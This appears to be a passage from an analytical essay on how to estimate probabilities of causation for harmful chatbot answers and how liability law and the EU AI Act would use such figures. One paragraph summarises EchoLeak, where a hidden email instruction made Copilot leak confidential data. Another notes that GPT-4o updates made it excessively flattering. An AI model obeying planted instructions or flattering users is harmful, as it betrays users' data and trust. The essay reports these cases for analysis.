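A provider that records every conversation does not depend on users' reports, but it still has to find the harmful answers. Doctors cannot read a million conversations, so the provider would probably use an automatic classifier.

Missed harms have the same effect as unreported ones, and they cancel out if the classifier misses the same fraction for every combination. False alarms do not cancel. Suppose the classifier catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 0.5% of safe ones:

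| Prompt | Flagged without safeguard | Flagged with safeguard | Apparent PN | True PN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse | 9.45% | 2.29% | 76% | 80% |
| Ordinary | 0.95% | 0.59% | 38% | 80% |

The PN here assumes monotonicity. With ordinary prompts, harm is so rare that most flags are false alarms. These false alarms occur about equally often with both versions, so they make the versions look more alike than they are, which favours the developer. Doctors could correct this by reviewing the roughly 18,000 flagged answers.

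Even a perfectly labelled log gives only the observed harm rates, which by Tian and Pearl's results put no limits on the probability of necessity (PN) when confounding is possible. The log can help an analyst adjust for recorded differences, such as the patient's complaint, but not for unrecorded ones.

### When users choose their own model

Confounding can affect the model factor as well as the prompt factor if people choose which model to use. Suppose 1,000 people each ask a medical question, half using assistant A and half assistant B. A gives harmful advice in 50 of its 500 conversations (10%), and B in 5 of 500 (1%). The relative risk is 10, so the log alone suggests that at least 90% of the harms on A would not have occurred on B.

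However, people with complicated problems may prefer A. An investigator therefore replays all 1,000 prompts on both assistants, and finds harm rates of 8% for A and 3% for B. Assume for now that each assistant always gives the same answer to the same prompt. B then gives 30 harmful answers, and only 5 of these are to its own users' prompts, so the other 25 are to prompts from A's users. The same subtraction for A completes the table:

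| Prompts written by | Harmful on A | Harmful on B |
|---|---|---|
| A's 500 users | 50 (10%) | 25 (5%) |
| B's 500 users | 30 (6%) | 5 (1%) |
| Everyone | 80 (8%) | 30 (3%) |

A's users asked questions that were harder for both assistants. In the log, the rate of harmful outputs is 10% for A and 1% for B, but B's rate on the questions A's users asked is 5%.

PN is the proportion of A's 50 harmful answers that would have been safe on B. If the 25 prompts that B answers harmfully are all among the 50 that A answered harmfully, B would have prevented the other 25 harms, and PN is 50%. If they are all among the 450 prompts that A answered safely, B would have prevented all 50 harms, and PN is 100%. The combined bounds are therefore 50% to 100%.

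An analyst who used the replay without considering who wrote each prompt would also be misled, concluding from the overall rates of 8% and 3% that PN is at least 62.5%. That would be correct for someone whose prompt was drawn at random from all 1,000, but the people harmed on A had chosen A.

The log is essential for PN, but in this case it does not narrow the experimental bounds on PNS, the probability that a factor is both necessary and sufficient. PNS is between 5% and 8% with or without the log. Li and Pearl calculated how much a log can be expected to narrow these bounds, and the expected gain is largest when both harm rates are near 50%. At the rates in this case, 8% and 3%, their formula gives an expected rise in the lower bound of less than one percentage point.

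To calculate these bounds on PN, the investigator only needs to run the prompts of A's users on B. If B always gave the same answer to the same prompt, running just the 50 harmful ones would give the exact PN. If outputs are random, the investigator also needs an assumption about shared chance, as for any replay. If the 1,000 people are a sample of all users, the small counts also make the lower bound of 50% uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 20% to 70%.

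### When the model shapes the prompt

In a long conversation, the model's earlier replies can affect the user's later prompts. Suppose the man first reports only a tight chest, and the model without the safeguard replies that it is probably a strained muscle. He writes back that his friend also thinks it's nothing, and the model then advises him to wait until Monday. With the safeguard, the first reply might have included a question about breathlessness, and he might never have mentioned his friend.

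This violates Luo and colleagues' assumption that neither factor affects the other. *Mediated probabilities of causation* (Rubinstein, Cuellar and Malinsky, 2024) instead treats the second factor as a mediator, a step through which the first factor can affect the outcome. In this example, the mediator is the man's remark about his friend.

They consider only cases like this one, where the safeguard was missing, the user made the remark and the final answer was harmful. The total mediated probability of causation is the probability that the answer would have been safe if the safeguard had been there from the start, allowing for any change in what the user wrote. It has two parts:

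- The probability of indirect causation covers cases where the change in the user's message would have been enough to prevent the harm, even with the safeguard still missing.
- The probability of direct causation covers cases where that change would not have been enough, but restoring the safeguard as well would have prevented the harm.

Let g₁ be the share of users who make the remark when the safeguard is missing, and g₀ the share who make it when the safeguard is present. Under the assumptions discussed below:

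Indirect = (1 − r₁₀/r₁₁) × (1 − g₀/g₁)

Total = (1 − r₀₀/r₁₁) × (1 − g₀/g₁) + (1 − r₀₁/r₁₁) × g₀/g₁

Direct = Total − Indirect

Suppose the harm rates are the same as in the running example, and that 20% of users make the remark to the model without the safeguard and 12% make it to the model with the safeguard. Of those who made it without the safeguard, 12 in 20, or 60%, would have made it with the safeguard too. The other 40% made it because of the model's earlier reply.

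| | Would have made the remark anyway | Made it because of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the harmful conversations | 60% | 40% |
| Harms prevented by changing only the user's message | 0% | 95% |
| Harms prevented by having the safeguard from the start | 80% | 99% |

The indirect probability is 40% × 95% = 38%, and the total is 60% × 80% + 40% × 99% = 87.6%. Subtracting the indirect probability from the total leaves 49.6% for direct causation. The earlier PN of 80% held the prompt fixed, so it left out the harm the safeguard would have prevented by changing the conversation.

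This also weakens the developer's argument that the prompt was to blame. The remark still has a PN of 95%, but 40% of the users who made it would not have done so with the safeguard. A court could hold the model responsible for those remarks. If it moved 40% of the prompt's equal-split share to the model, the model's share would rise from 42% to about 65%. This is one possible rule, and it does not follow from the mediated probabilities alone.

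The formulas depend on strong assumptions. The model version must be unconfounded, which the company can ensure by assigning it at random at the start of each conversation. Monotonicity must hold for the user's message as well as for the harm, so anyone who would tell the safeguarded model that a friend thinks it's nothing must also say so to the other model. This could fail if a user mentions the friend only to object to the safeguarded model's advice to call an ambulance.

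The most difficult assumption is cross-world ignorability, which requires that, among users with the same recorded characteristics, the way the model affects their message is unrelated to how the final answer would change with the model and message. Rubinstein and colleagues acknowledge that even a randomised experiment cannot guarantee this, though they consider violations generally hard to envision. Medical chatbots seem to offer an easy example, since vague symptoms could make a user easier to reassure and also make a dangerous answer more likely.

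Even without this assumption, the indirect probability cannot exceed the probability that the missing safeguard caused the remark, which is 1 − g₀/g₁, or 40% here. If monotonicity holds for the remark, the company can estimate this upper bound by assigning model versions to users at random and counting how many users make the remark with each version.

Rubinstein and colleagues tested their method on simulated samples of 1,000 people, not on a real dispute. When the simulated estimates of the underlying rates were accurate, the 95% confidence interval for the indirect probability contained the true value 96% of the time. With poor estimates, this fell to 80%. The method also allows only one yes-or-no mediator, whereas a long conversation has many messages that affect one another.

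*Mediation Analysis for Probabilities of Causation* (2024) proposes another set of direct and indirect measures and reports that they all differ from those of Rubinstein and colleagues. An expert who says that the model "indirectly caused" a harm should therefore say which definition they are using.

### What databases and providers record

Public incident databases mostly contain reports of harm, without data on traffic. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) lists the fields of two of them. The AI Incident Database records a title, a description, a date, and the alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties. AIAAIC adds details such as the country, the sector, and the system's name and purpose. Neither list includes the prompt, the model version or the amount of traffic.

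The databases are also difficult to combine. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found only six compatible fields between them. An analyst who added up their entries could count widely reported incidents twice, which would increase the bias from unequal reporting.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that the AI Incident Database and a similar OECD project draw on news articles. This makes many entries a poor basis for comparing models, because journalists look for striking stories and well-known products.

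Even a well-documented case can lack the details needed to assign causes. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a vulnerability researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which a hidden instruction in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential information. The public advisories describe the attack, but they don't show whether the model mistook the instruction for a genuine request or complied despite signs that it was malicious. They also give too little detail about Copilot's filters for an outsider to work out what a better filter would have changed.

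Providers have much better records, but may not keep them for long. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic's policy in 2025 was to store inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default.

Keeping suspicious conversations for longer makes sense for security, but it can distort later comparisons. After 30 days, the remaining records would contain too many adverse prompts and too few ordinary, harmless conversations. If the company has also deleted its traffic counts, the log no longer represents overall usage and is only a collection of harm reports.

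The company can avoid this without keeping everyone's medical questions. The four traffic counts in the running example contain no personal information, so it could store them indefinitely. It could also keep every harmful conversation and a random 1% of the others. An analyst would multiply the number of conversations in the 1% sample by 100 to estimate how many weren't harmful, and could replay the sample to check for confounding.

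### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act contains logging duties for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Whether the medical assistant would be one depends on its intended purpose. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes the following requirements:

| Subject | Requirement | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime | 12 |
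| Retention of logs | Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise | 19 and 26 |
| Retention of documents | Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years after releasing the system | 18 |
| Access | Providers must give the competent authorities access to the logs on a reasoned request | 21 |

Article 12 of the EU AI Act mostly describes what the logs are for, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system, rather than what they must contain. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in a crowd by their face. Even there, the only input data that must be logged are those that led to a match. An investigator could count how often someone used the system, but might be unable to compare the inputs that led to a match with those that didn't.

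A lawsuit can easily begin more than six months after the conversation. By then, the company might have ten years of documentation about the model but no record of the conversation. Article 21 gives access to authorities but not to an injured user.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. Systems released before these dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

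Article 73's duty to report serious incidents still applies from 2 August 2026 because the amendment did not postpone it. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so it is hard to see whom the duty binds before then. The European Commission published draft guidance in September 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reported in mid-2026 that the final version had not yet been published.

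Once it takes effect, the European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) will require a provider to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link with the AI system or a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider must normally report within 15 days of learning of the incident. Deployers who identify a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the authorities.

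This test could cause unequal reporting. A provider may readily see a causal link when a safeguard was missing, but attribute a similar harm to the user when the safeguard was working. The official reports would then include too many joint cases relative to those with only an adverse prompt, and the missing safeguard's PN would look too high. A provider worried about liability might instead deny the link when its safeguard was missing, which would have the opposite effect. Traffic counts would not correct either distortion. The authorities would also need to know about harms the provider investigated but decided not to report.

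Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for the most powerful models, have separate reporting deadlines. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, they have 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report serious harm to health, with a final report due within 60 days of resolving the incident. Ezell and colleagues quote a draft of the EU's code of practice for such models, under which providers would report the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable". A provider that first hears of a death after deleting the conversation may be able to reconstruct little of that chain.

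The 2026 amendment also lets the EU's AI Office order companies to keep data and provide access to certain AI systems, including many whose provider also developed the underlying model. These orders could preserve both the log and the means to replay it. However, the Office may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the Act, so an order to keep data would not by itself help an injured user in a claim for damages.

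### What a log would need to contain

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete records of inputs and outputs, along with details of the model, its settings and its tools. Their list is designed for investigating incidents. To estimate probabilities of causation as well, a company would also need to record how users came to have each model version, how it found each harm, and how much traffic each combination received. A log for the medical assistant would need these fields:

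- An identifier for the conversation and the time of each message, to connect a report of harm with the right record and show what came first.
- The exact version of the model, its standing instructions and its filters, with a history of changes. OpenAI suggested that several updates to its GPT-4o model, each of which looked beneficial alone, may together have made it excessively flattering. A single version name could hide such a combination.
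- How the user came to have that version, whether by random assignment, by default or by choice.
- Every user message in full, including those before the disputed one, and any files, web pages or tool results the model received.
- The sampling settings and the state of the random number generator, for an exact replay.
- For agents, the state of each tool before and after use, such as the contents of a calendar.
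- The model's answer, whether it was harmful, and who or what made that judgement. A random sample of answers that nobody flagged needs the same check.
- Facts about the case that neither factor could have changed, such as the patient's age and initial symptoms, to adjust for confounding and narrow the bounds.
- How the company learned of the harm, for example from a complaint, a classifier or a news story, to help estimate differences in reporting.
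- What the user did after the answer, if known, because the log of a conversation ends before the injury.
- The number of conversations for each combination of model and prompt, kept after the company deletes the conversations themselves.

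## What liability law asks and which figure answers it

Even with complete logs and a faithful replay, an injured user has to connect the figures to the questions a court decides. Judges rule on whether a breach or a defect caused an injury, who must compensate the victim, and how the parties should divide the cost, rather than on response types. The table matches questions like these to figures for the missing safeguard in the running example, assuming no confounding.

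| Legal question | Figure that bears on it | Missing safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Would the harm probably not have happened without the breach? | PN, which must exceed 50% | 80–100% |
| Did the breach materially increase the risk? | Harm rates with and without the factor | 10% and 2% |
| Would each party's conduct have been enough by itself? | Share of either-enough cases | 0–4% under monotonicity |
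| How much of the loss should each party bear? | Responsibility share, adjusted for fault | 42% under the equal-split rule |
| How dangerous was the product in ordinary use? | Harm rate with ordinary prompts | 0.5% |

People can easily answer one of these questions with the figure for another, for example by citing the low harm rate on ordinary prompts when the question is about causation.

### Whether the harm would have happened anyway

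In the UK Supreme Court case *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), Lord Phillips states the ordinary English rule that a claimant must prove, on the balance of probabilities, that the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's wrongdoing. This means the probability of necessity (PN) must exceed 50%, with the wrongdoing as the factor and the injury as the outcome.

The test is all or nothing. The judgment describes the case of a boy who injured his hip falling from a tree. A hospital failed to diagnose the injury for five days. The trial judge found a 75% chance that the hip would have deteriorated anyway, and awarded damages for the 25% chance the boy had lost. The House of Lords, then the highest court, awarded him nothing for that lost chance. Conversely, a claimant with a PN of 80% receives full damages, not 80% of them. Lord Brown calls this "rough justice", which overcompensates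 some claimants and leaves others with nothing.

Both the missing safeguard and the adverse prompt can pass this test, so the developer gains little by proving that the prompt was a cause unless it can also show that the user was at fault.

When the interval for PN includes 50%, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. If a conversation goes wrong in 50% of replays without the safeguard and 40% with it, PN could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. With those figures alone, a claimant who had to prove causation would lose, and so would a company that had to disprove it.

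The claimant must also prove what caused the injury, so a high PN for the output may not be enough. If the man with the tight chest already meant to stay at home, even a safeguard that guaranteed a safe answer might have had only a 37% chance of sending him to hospital, the figure mentioned earlier. His claim would then fail the but-for test, although the safeguard would very probably have changed the answer he received.

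### Doubling of risk

Lawyers often use relative risk as a shortcut to the but-for test. If an exposure more than doubles the risk of a disease and there is no confounding, PN is above 50%. The Court of Appeal accepted this reasoning in 2007 for a man with bladder cancer who had been exposed to the same group of carcinogens at a dye works and in cigarette smoke. Expert evidence showed that the exposure at work had more than doubled the risk from smoking, and he won.

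The test does not work in reverse, so a relative risk below two does not prove that the exposure was not the cause. The trial judge in Enid Costello's case treated it as proof. Costello died of mesothelioma, a cancer nearly always caused by asbestos. From 1966 to 1984 she had worked for Greif or its predecessors in a factory that made steel drums, mostly in an office but sometimes in areas with asbestos dust. The judge found that this had raised her risk from 24 to 28.39 cases per million, a relative risk of about 1.18. Because the risk had not doubled, he dismissed the claim and concluded that the cancer "was caused by her environmental exposure to asbestos", meaning the fibres that everyone breathes.

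These figures give a lower bound on PN of (28.39 − 24) / 28.39, or 15%. The upper bound is 100% because the disease is so rare. PN is exactly 15% only under monotonicity. That assumption is believable for asbestos, so a claim based on these figures alone would probably have failed an ordinary but-for test. But the judge went beyond "not proved" and found that something else was the cause. That finding required the monotonicity assumption, which he did not state. He also acknowledged that he could use only "the broadest sorts of estimates" for the exposure.

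Even when monotonicity holds, comparing how many people fall ill can miss part of the harm. An exposure may cause people to develop a disease earlier than they would have without it. They lose years of health, but the number of cases stays the same.

Concluding from a low relative risk that causation is unlikely is even riskier for a chatbot, because a safeguard can cause some harms while preventing others. If the harm rate is 10% without a safeguard and 8% with it, the relative risk is only 1.25, but the probability of necessity (PN) could be anywhere from 20% to 100%.

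Judges can make the overlap assumption without noticing. Lord Rodger imagines 100 workers exposed to brick dust, of whom 30 would develop dermatitis if they could shower after work and 70 if they could not. He reasons that a sick worker who had no shower is either one of the 30 who would have fallen ill anyway or one of the other 40, which gives a PN of 40/70, or 57%. This assumes that everyone who would fall ill with a shower would also fall ill without one. Without that assumption, PN could be as high as 100%. The assumption is reasonable for showers but much less so for software that rewrites medical advice.

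### Why Greif still had to pay

The UK Supreme Court found for Mrs Costello's daughter under English law's special rule for mesothelioma, without relying on doubling of risk. The House of Lords created the rule in *Fairchild* (2002) because nobody can tell which fibres started a tumour. A claimant needs to prove only that the defendant's breach materially increased the risk. "Material" here means more than trivial, and an increase of 18% was enough.

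The size of the award depends on another choice. In *Barker* (2006), the House of Lords limited each defendant's liability to its contribution to the risk. Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma later that year and made every liable defendant responsible for the whole loss. Applied to Mrs Costello's case, the three approaches give very different results:

| Approach | Greif's liability |
|---|---|
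| But-for test, with PN at 15% | Nothing |
| Contribution to the risk, counting fibres in the general air | About 15% |
| Full liability for a material increase in risk | 100% |

All three use the same pair of risk figures, so an expert who reports "15%" has not told the court how much the defendant owes.

### Three disputes about models and prompts

In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a German court had to decide whether OpenAI or its users were responsible for ChatGPT's output. GEMA, which manages music rights, sued because ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine songs. OpenAI argued that the users were responsible, since their prompts had produced the text. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held OpenAI responsible because the prompts were simple and OpenAI had chosen the training data and built the models. The court left open whether control might pass to a user who deliberately provokes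 an output. The judgment was still open to appeal when the court delivered it.

In this copyright case, the court was deciding who had copied the lyrics, not who had caused an injury. Its reasoning still shows why a but-for cause may carry no responsibility. ChatGPT would not have produced the lyrics without a request for them, so the prompt was necessary compared with no prompt at all. But a plain request is an ordinary prompt (M = 0), and only a provocative one counts as a prompt factor here.

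In *Raine v OpenAI*, the person harmed was the user himself, a teenager who died by suicide. His parents allege that ChatGPT contributed to his death, and OpenAI pleads in its defence that his misuse caused it "in whole or in part".

To argue that misuse caused the harm "in whole", OpenAI could try to show that the teenager would have died whatever the chatbot had written. To argue that misuse caused it "in part", OpenAI would only have to show, on causation, that the misuse was also necessary for the harm. The court would still have to decide how much to blame a distressed teenager for breaking the terms of use, and it could not determine that from harm rates.

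In the suit against OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the plaintiffs allege that the accused man's exchanges with ChatGPT contributed to the attack. The PN could be much higher if ChatGPT is compared with a chatbot that refuses to answer than if it is compared with the web searches he might have made instead. Even a PN near 100% would not settle whether OpenAI is liable, because a court may hold that another person's deliberate crime relieves the company of liability.

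### The English statement of July 2026

*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, gives the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view of how English law deals with such disputes. The taskforce is a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. Its statement came out in July 2026 and does not bind the courts, according to Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026).

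The Taskforce expects the but-for test to work in many AI cases. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the Taskforce suggests simulations with different inputs or guardrails as evidence of causation, which is the same as replay. If the defendant failed to keep the relevant records, a court may draw inferences against it or view the claimant's evidence more generously. A company that deletes a model's weights therefore risks strengthening the claimant's case as well as losing its own best evidence.

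The Taskforce discusses two alternatives for cases where the but-for test does not work. One is the *Fairchild* rule about increased risk, which courts have not applied outside personal injury. The other is material contribution to damage, which can make a party liable for contributing to a harm even if the claimant cannot show that the contribution was necessary for the harm to occur.

Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech old law part 2*, describe the Taskforce's example of two waste plants, one run by people and the other by an AI system. Each negligently discharges the same amount into a river, and together they push the pollution above a threshold. But if neither discharge would have crossed the threshold alone, removing either would have prevented the harm, so each plant passes the but-for test and the claimant needs no special doctrine.

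Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) describes the doctrine as covering contributions that were neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm. This requires at least three contributors. With only two, if the missing safeguard was not necessary, the prompt alone would have produced the harm and was therefore sufficient. Suppose instead that the contributors were the missing safeguard, a clinic's instruction to keep patients calm and the adverse prompt, and that any two of them would have produced the harm but one alone would not. Each then has a PN of zero.

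Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) instead describes harms that would have occurred in any event, so that no single contribution was a but-for cause. That wording could include either-enough cases, which the version in Mishcon de Reya's account leaves out. The difference hardly matters in the running example, where such cases make up at most 4% of the harms that occur when both factors are present. If each factor often caused harm alone, the difference could matter a lot. In the earlier example with harm rates of 4%, 4% and 8%, either-enough cases could account for nearly half of the harms.

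Both accounts concern several wrongdoers. A developer and a clinic could be wrongdoers, but a patient who repeats a friend's opinion has probably breached no duty to anyone. His conduct matters mainly to contributory negligence, a partial defence that reduces damages when the injured person was also at fault.

Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the Taskforce as saying that courts reduce damages according to how seriously the injured person was at fault and how much that fault contributed to the harm. A responsibility share can help courts assess only the second. If the man with the tight chest was not careless, his damages are not reduced, even though the equal-split rule assigns 57% of the responsibility to his prompt.

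The Taskforce's examples also suggest that courts will look beyond the prompt to how the user handled the system or its output. In these examples, users are at fault for ignoring a system's warnings, failing to step in when errors first appear, or following an AI's driving route despite knowing of avoidable hazards. A judge may therefore give more weight to the man's decision to wait until Monday than to his remark about his friend, but the 57% figure accounts only for the remark.

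According to Pinsent Masons, the Taskforce considers a developer unlikely to be liable for someone else's deliberate misuse of an AI unless the AI was obviously dangerous, or the developer had the power to prevent the misuse and should have used it. It considers liability highly likely when the AI causes harm by acting autonomously, unless that kind of act was unforeseeable.

### The EU's new product liability rules

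EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to bring their laws into line with *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces the 1985 product liability rules and expressly treats software as a product. The English position is narrower, since the Taskforce thinks the Consumer Protection Act 1987 is unlikely to cover pure software or most chatbots.

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the old rules continue to govern earlier ones. Because companies update chatbots so often, parties may well dispute whether a given version is a new product. The articles most relevant to the model and the prompt are:

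| Article | Rule |
|---|---|
| 9 | A claimant with a plausible case can obtain relevant evidence that the defendant has, within what is necessary and proportionate |
| 10(1) | The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them |
| 10(2) | The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, and in two other situations |
| 10(3) | The court presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect |
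| 10(4) | The court presumes the defect, the link or both if proof is excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what remains unproved is likely |
| 12 and 14 | The victim can claim the whole loss from any liable company, which can then seek repayment from the others under national law |
| 13(1) | A third party's contribution does not reduce the company's liability |
| 13(2) | The injured person's fault may reduce the company's liability or remove it |

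Article 9 could give a claimant the traffic counts and harm rates that public incident databases lack. But it covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, and its wording doesn't settle whether a court could order a replay that nobody has yet run. A company that deleted a conversation after 30 days might also argue that the deletion was not a failure to disclose. The claimant could then argue under Article 10(4) that the missing record makes proof excessively difficult.

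The presumption in Article 10(3) changes which bound of the PN interval matters. If a missing safeguard counts as a defect, and dangerous medical advice led to an injury, that injury is the kind of damage one would expect from the defect. The company may rebut the presumption. If rebutting it means showing that the defect probably made no difference, the upper bound on PN must be below 50%.

With no confounding but without monotonicity, that bound is (1 − r₀) / r₁ in the earlier notation. It can fall below 50% only if more than half of conversations would be harmful even without the defect, so a company cannot rebut the presumption with harm rates alone when the harm is rare. Under monotonicity, a relative risk below two would be enough to rebut it, so the company has a strong reason to argue that its safeguard never causes harm.

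Replaying the man's message may give the company a better answer. If the message leads to dangerous advice in 95% of runs without the safeguard and 90% with it, the probability of necessity (PN) is at most 10/95, or about 11%. The company could then argue convincingly that the message would probably have led to dangerous advice even with the safeguard.

The claimant must first establish a defect or have the court presume one. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect, taking into account reasonably foreseeable use. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so showing that another version of the assistant has the safeguard does not by itself establish a defect.

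The legal standard for a defect also affects the choice of reference model. The defect must have caused the damage, so the natural comparison is with a version safe enough to meet the standard, which may not be the best one available. Compared with the full safeguard, the PN of the missing safeguard is at least 80%. If the weaker safeguard described earlier would have met the standard, the lower bound drops to 20%. Whether the claimant can prove causation may therefore depend on how much safety patients are entitled to expect.

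Article 13 treats a user's contribution differently depending on whether the user was the person injured. If the man wrote the prompt himself, his fault may reduce or eliminate his compensation, whereas the Taskforce says that contributory negligence in England can never eliminate it. If a neighbour wrote the prompt for him, the neighbour's contribution does not change the company's liability to the man, unless the man is legally responsible for the neighbour. The harm rates and causal shares are the same in both cases.

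The directive would also treat deliberate misuse more strictly than the Taskforce does, at least once a claimant has shown that a defect and a third party's act together caused the damage. A criminal's prompt would then not reduce the victim's compensation. The claimant would still have to prove that the model was defective, and a company could dispute whether the crime was a foreseeable use.

### Full recovery first, division later

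Under Article 12's rule of joint and several liability, the victim can recover the whole loss from one liable defendant, who bears the trouble and risk of collecting from the others. The division of responsibility matters to the companies but does not reduce the victim's award.

Consider again the clinic that told the assistant to keep patients calm. Suppose the man's loss is €100,000, he was not at fault, and the developer and the clinic are both liable. Because his prompt is not a wrong, it can stay fixed while the analyst compares the other two factors:

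| With the adverse prompt | Neutral instruction | "Keep patients calm" |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard present | 1% | 2% |
| Safeguard missing | 4% | 10% |

The equal-split formula gives the missing safeguard 55%, the instruction 35% and the background 10%. The man can still recover all €100,000 from the clinic. If the clinic then claims against the developer and the court divides the loss in proportion to their causal shares, the developer would repay about €61,000 and the clinic would bear about €39,000. A national court could choose other proportions, for example if the developer had warned the clinic against such instructions.

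English law can produce a similar sequence even without a defective product. The Taskforce's example is a hospital trust that uses a diagnostic tool from another company. According to A&O Shearman, the trust could be liable for harm from a fault in the tool even after taking all reasonable steps, because it cannot delegate its duty to protect patients. The trust would then seek a contribution from the developer.

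Contracts can change who finally pays. Article 15 prevents a company from using a contract to limit its liability to the injured person, but Article 12 allows a manufacturer to waive its right of recourse against a small business that supplied defective software. A clinic that has validly given up its claim cannot use a causal share of 61% to recover any money.

### The case for statistical shares

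A judge who has to divide a loss will reach some percentage with or without statistics. In Sienkiewicz, Lady Hale doubts that doubling of risk is an appropriate test of causation, but asks why judges' hunches about human behaviour should count for more than well-researched statistical associations. She points out that judges are unrepresentative of the population, so their hunches may be unreliable. Lord Phillips expects courts to need epidemiological evidence when they divide liability for mesothelioma between defendants, because they have nothing better to use.

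The steps behind a statistical share are also open to inspection, unlike those behind a judge's impression. The developer can challenge the harm rates, the reference prompt or the equal-split rule separately, and the court can see how much each change would affect the result. The other side has much less to test if an expert only asserts that the user was "mostly responsible".

The usual objection is that figures about a group do not prove what happened in one case. The UK Supreme Court discusses a town with three blue taxis and one yellow one. If an unseen taxi knocks someone down, there is a 75% chance, based on those numbers, that it was blue. Yet most judges would be reluctant to hold the owner of the blue taxis liable on that basis alone. They would want evidence from the accident itself, such as a blue taxi with a dent in the right place.

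The judges disagree about how strong this objection is. Lord Rodger would require some further, non-statistical evidence unless a special rule applies. Lord Mance thinks the law should not treat people "and even companies" as statistics, and Lord Kerr worries that epidemiological evidence may carry a false air of authority. Lord Dyson thinks very strong statistical evidence could in principle be enough. These remarks do not bind later courts, because the court decided the appeals under the special rule for mesothelioma.

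An AI company can answer part of the objection. The number of taxis in a town doesn't show how one accident happened, but a replay uses the man's own message and the version of the model that answered him. If the harm rate is close to 100% without the safeguard and close to 0% with it, the rates are more like the dent in the taxi, which is evidence about the particular accident, than like the count of taxis. Rates of 10% and 2% leave it uncertain whether the safeguard would have made a difference on that occasion.

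Figures from logs are more open to challenge because they depend on which group the analyst chooses. In the earlier table of unusual emergencies, the PN of the missing safeguard was 80% to 85% across all harmful conversations with an adverse prompt. It was 56% to 67% for the emergencies alone and 100% for the other conversations. The man could pass the but-for test on any of these figures, but in a closer case the choice of group would decide who won. An expert should therefore use the most specific group the data can support and explain why the man belongs to it.

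Better data cannot answer the objection about fault, because causal shares do not depend on the developer's conduct or the user's motives. A developer that removed the safeguard to save money has the same share as one that lost it through an error no reasonable test would have caught. In a negligence claim, the second developer might not be liable at all.

Using shares to limit what a victim can recover also has a practical drawback, because the victim bears the loss if a defendant can't pay. If the developer in the clinic example became insolvent and each company owed only its own share, the man would lose about €61,000 of his €100,000. Under joint and several liability, the clinic would have to pay the full amount and bear the loss from the developer's insolvency. Parliament chose joint and several liability for mesothelioma, where many of the employers responsible no longer exist by the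 time the disease appears.
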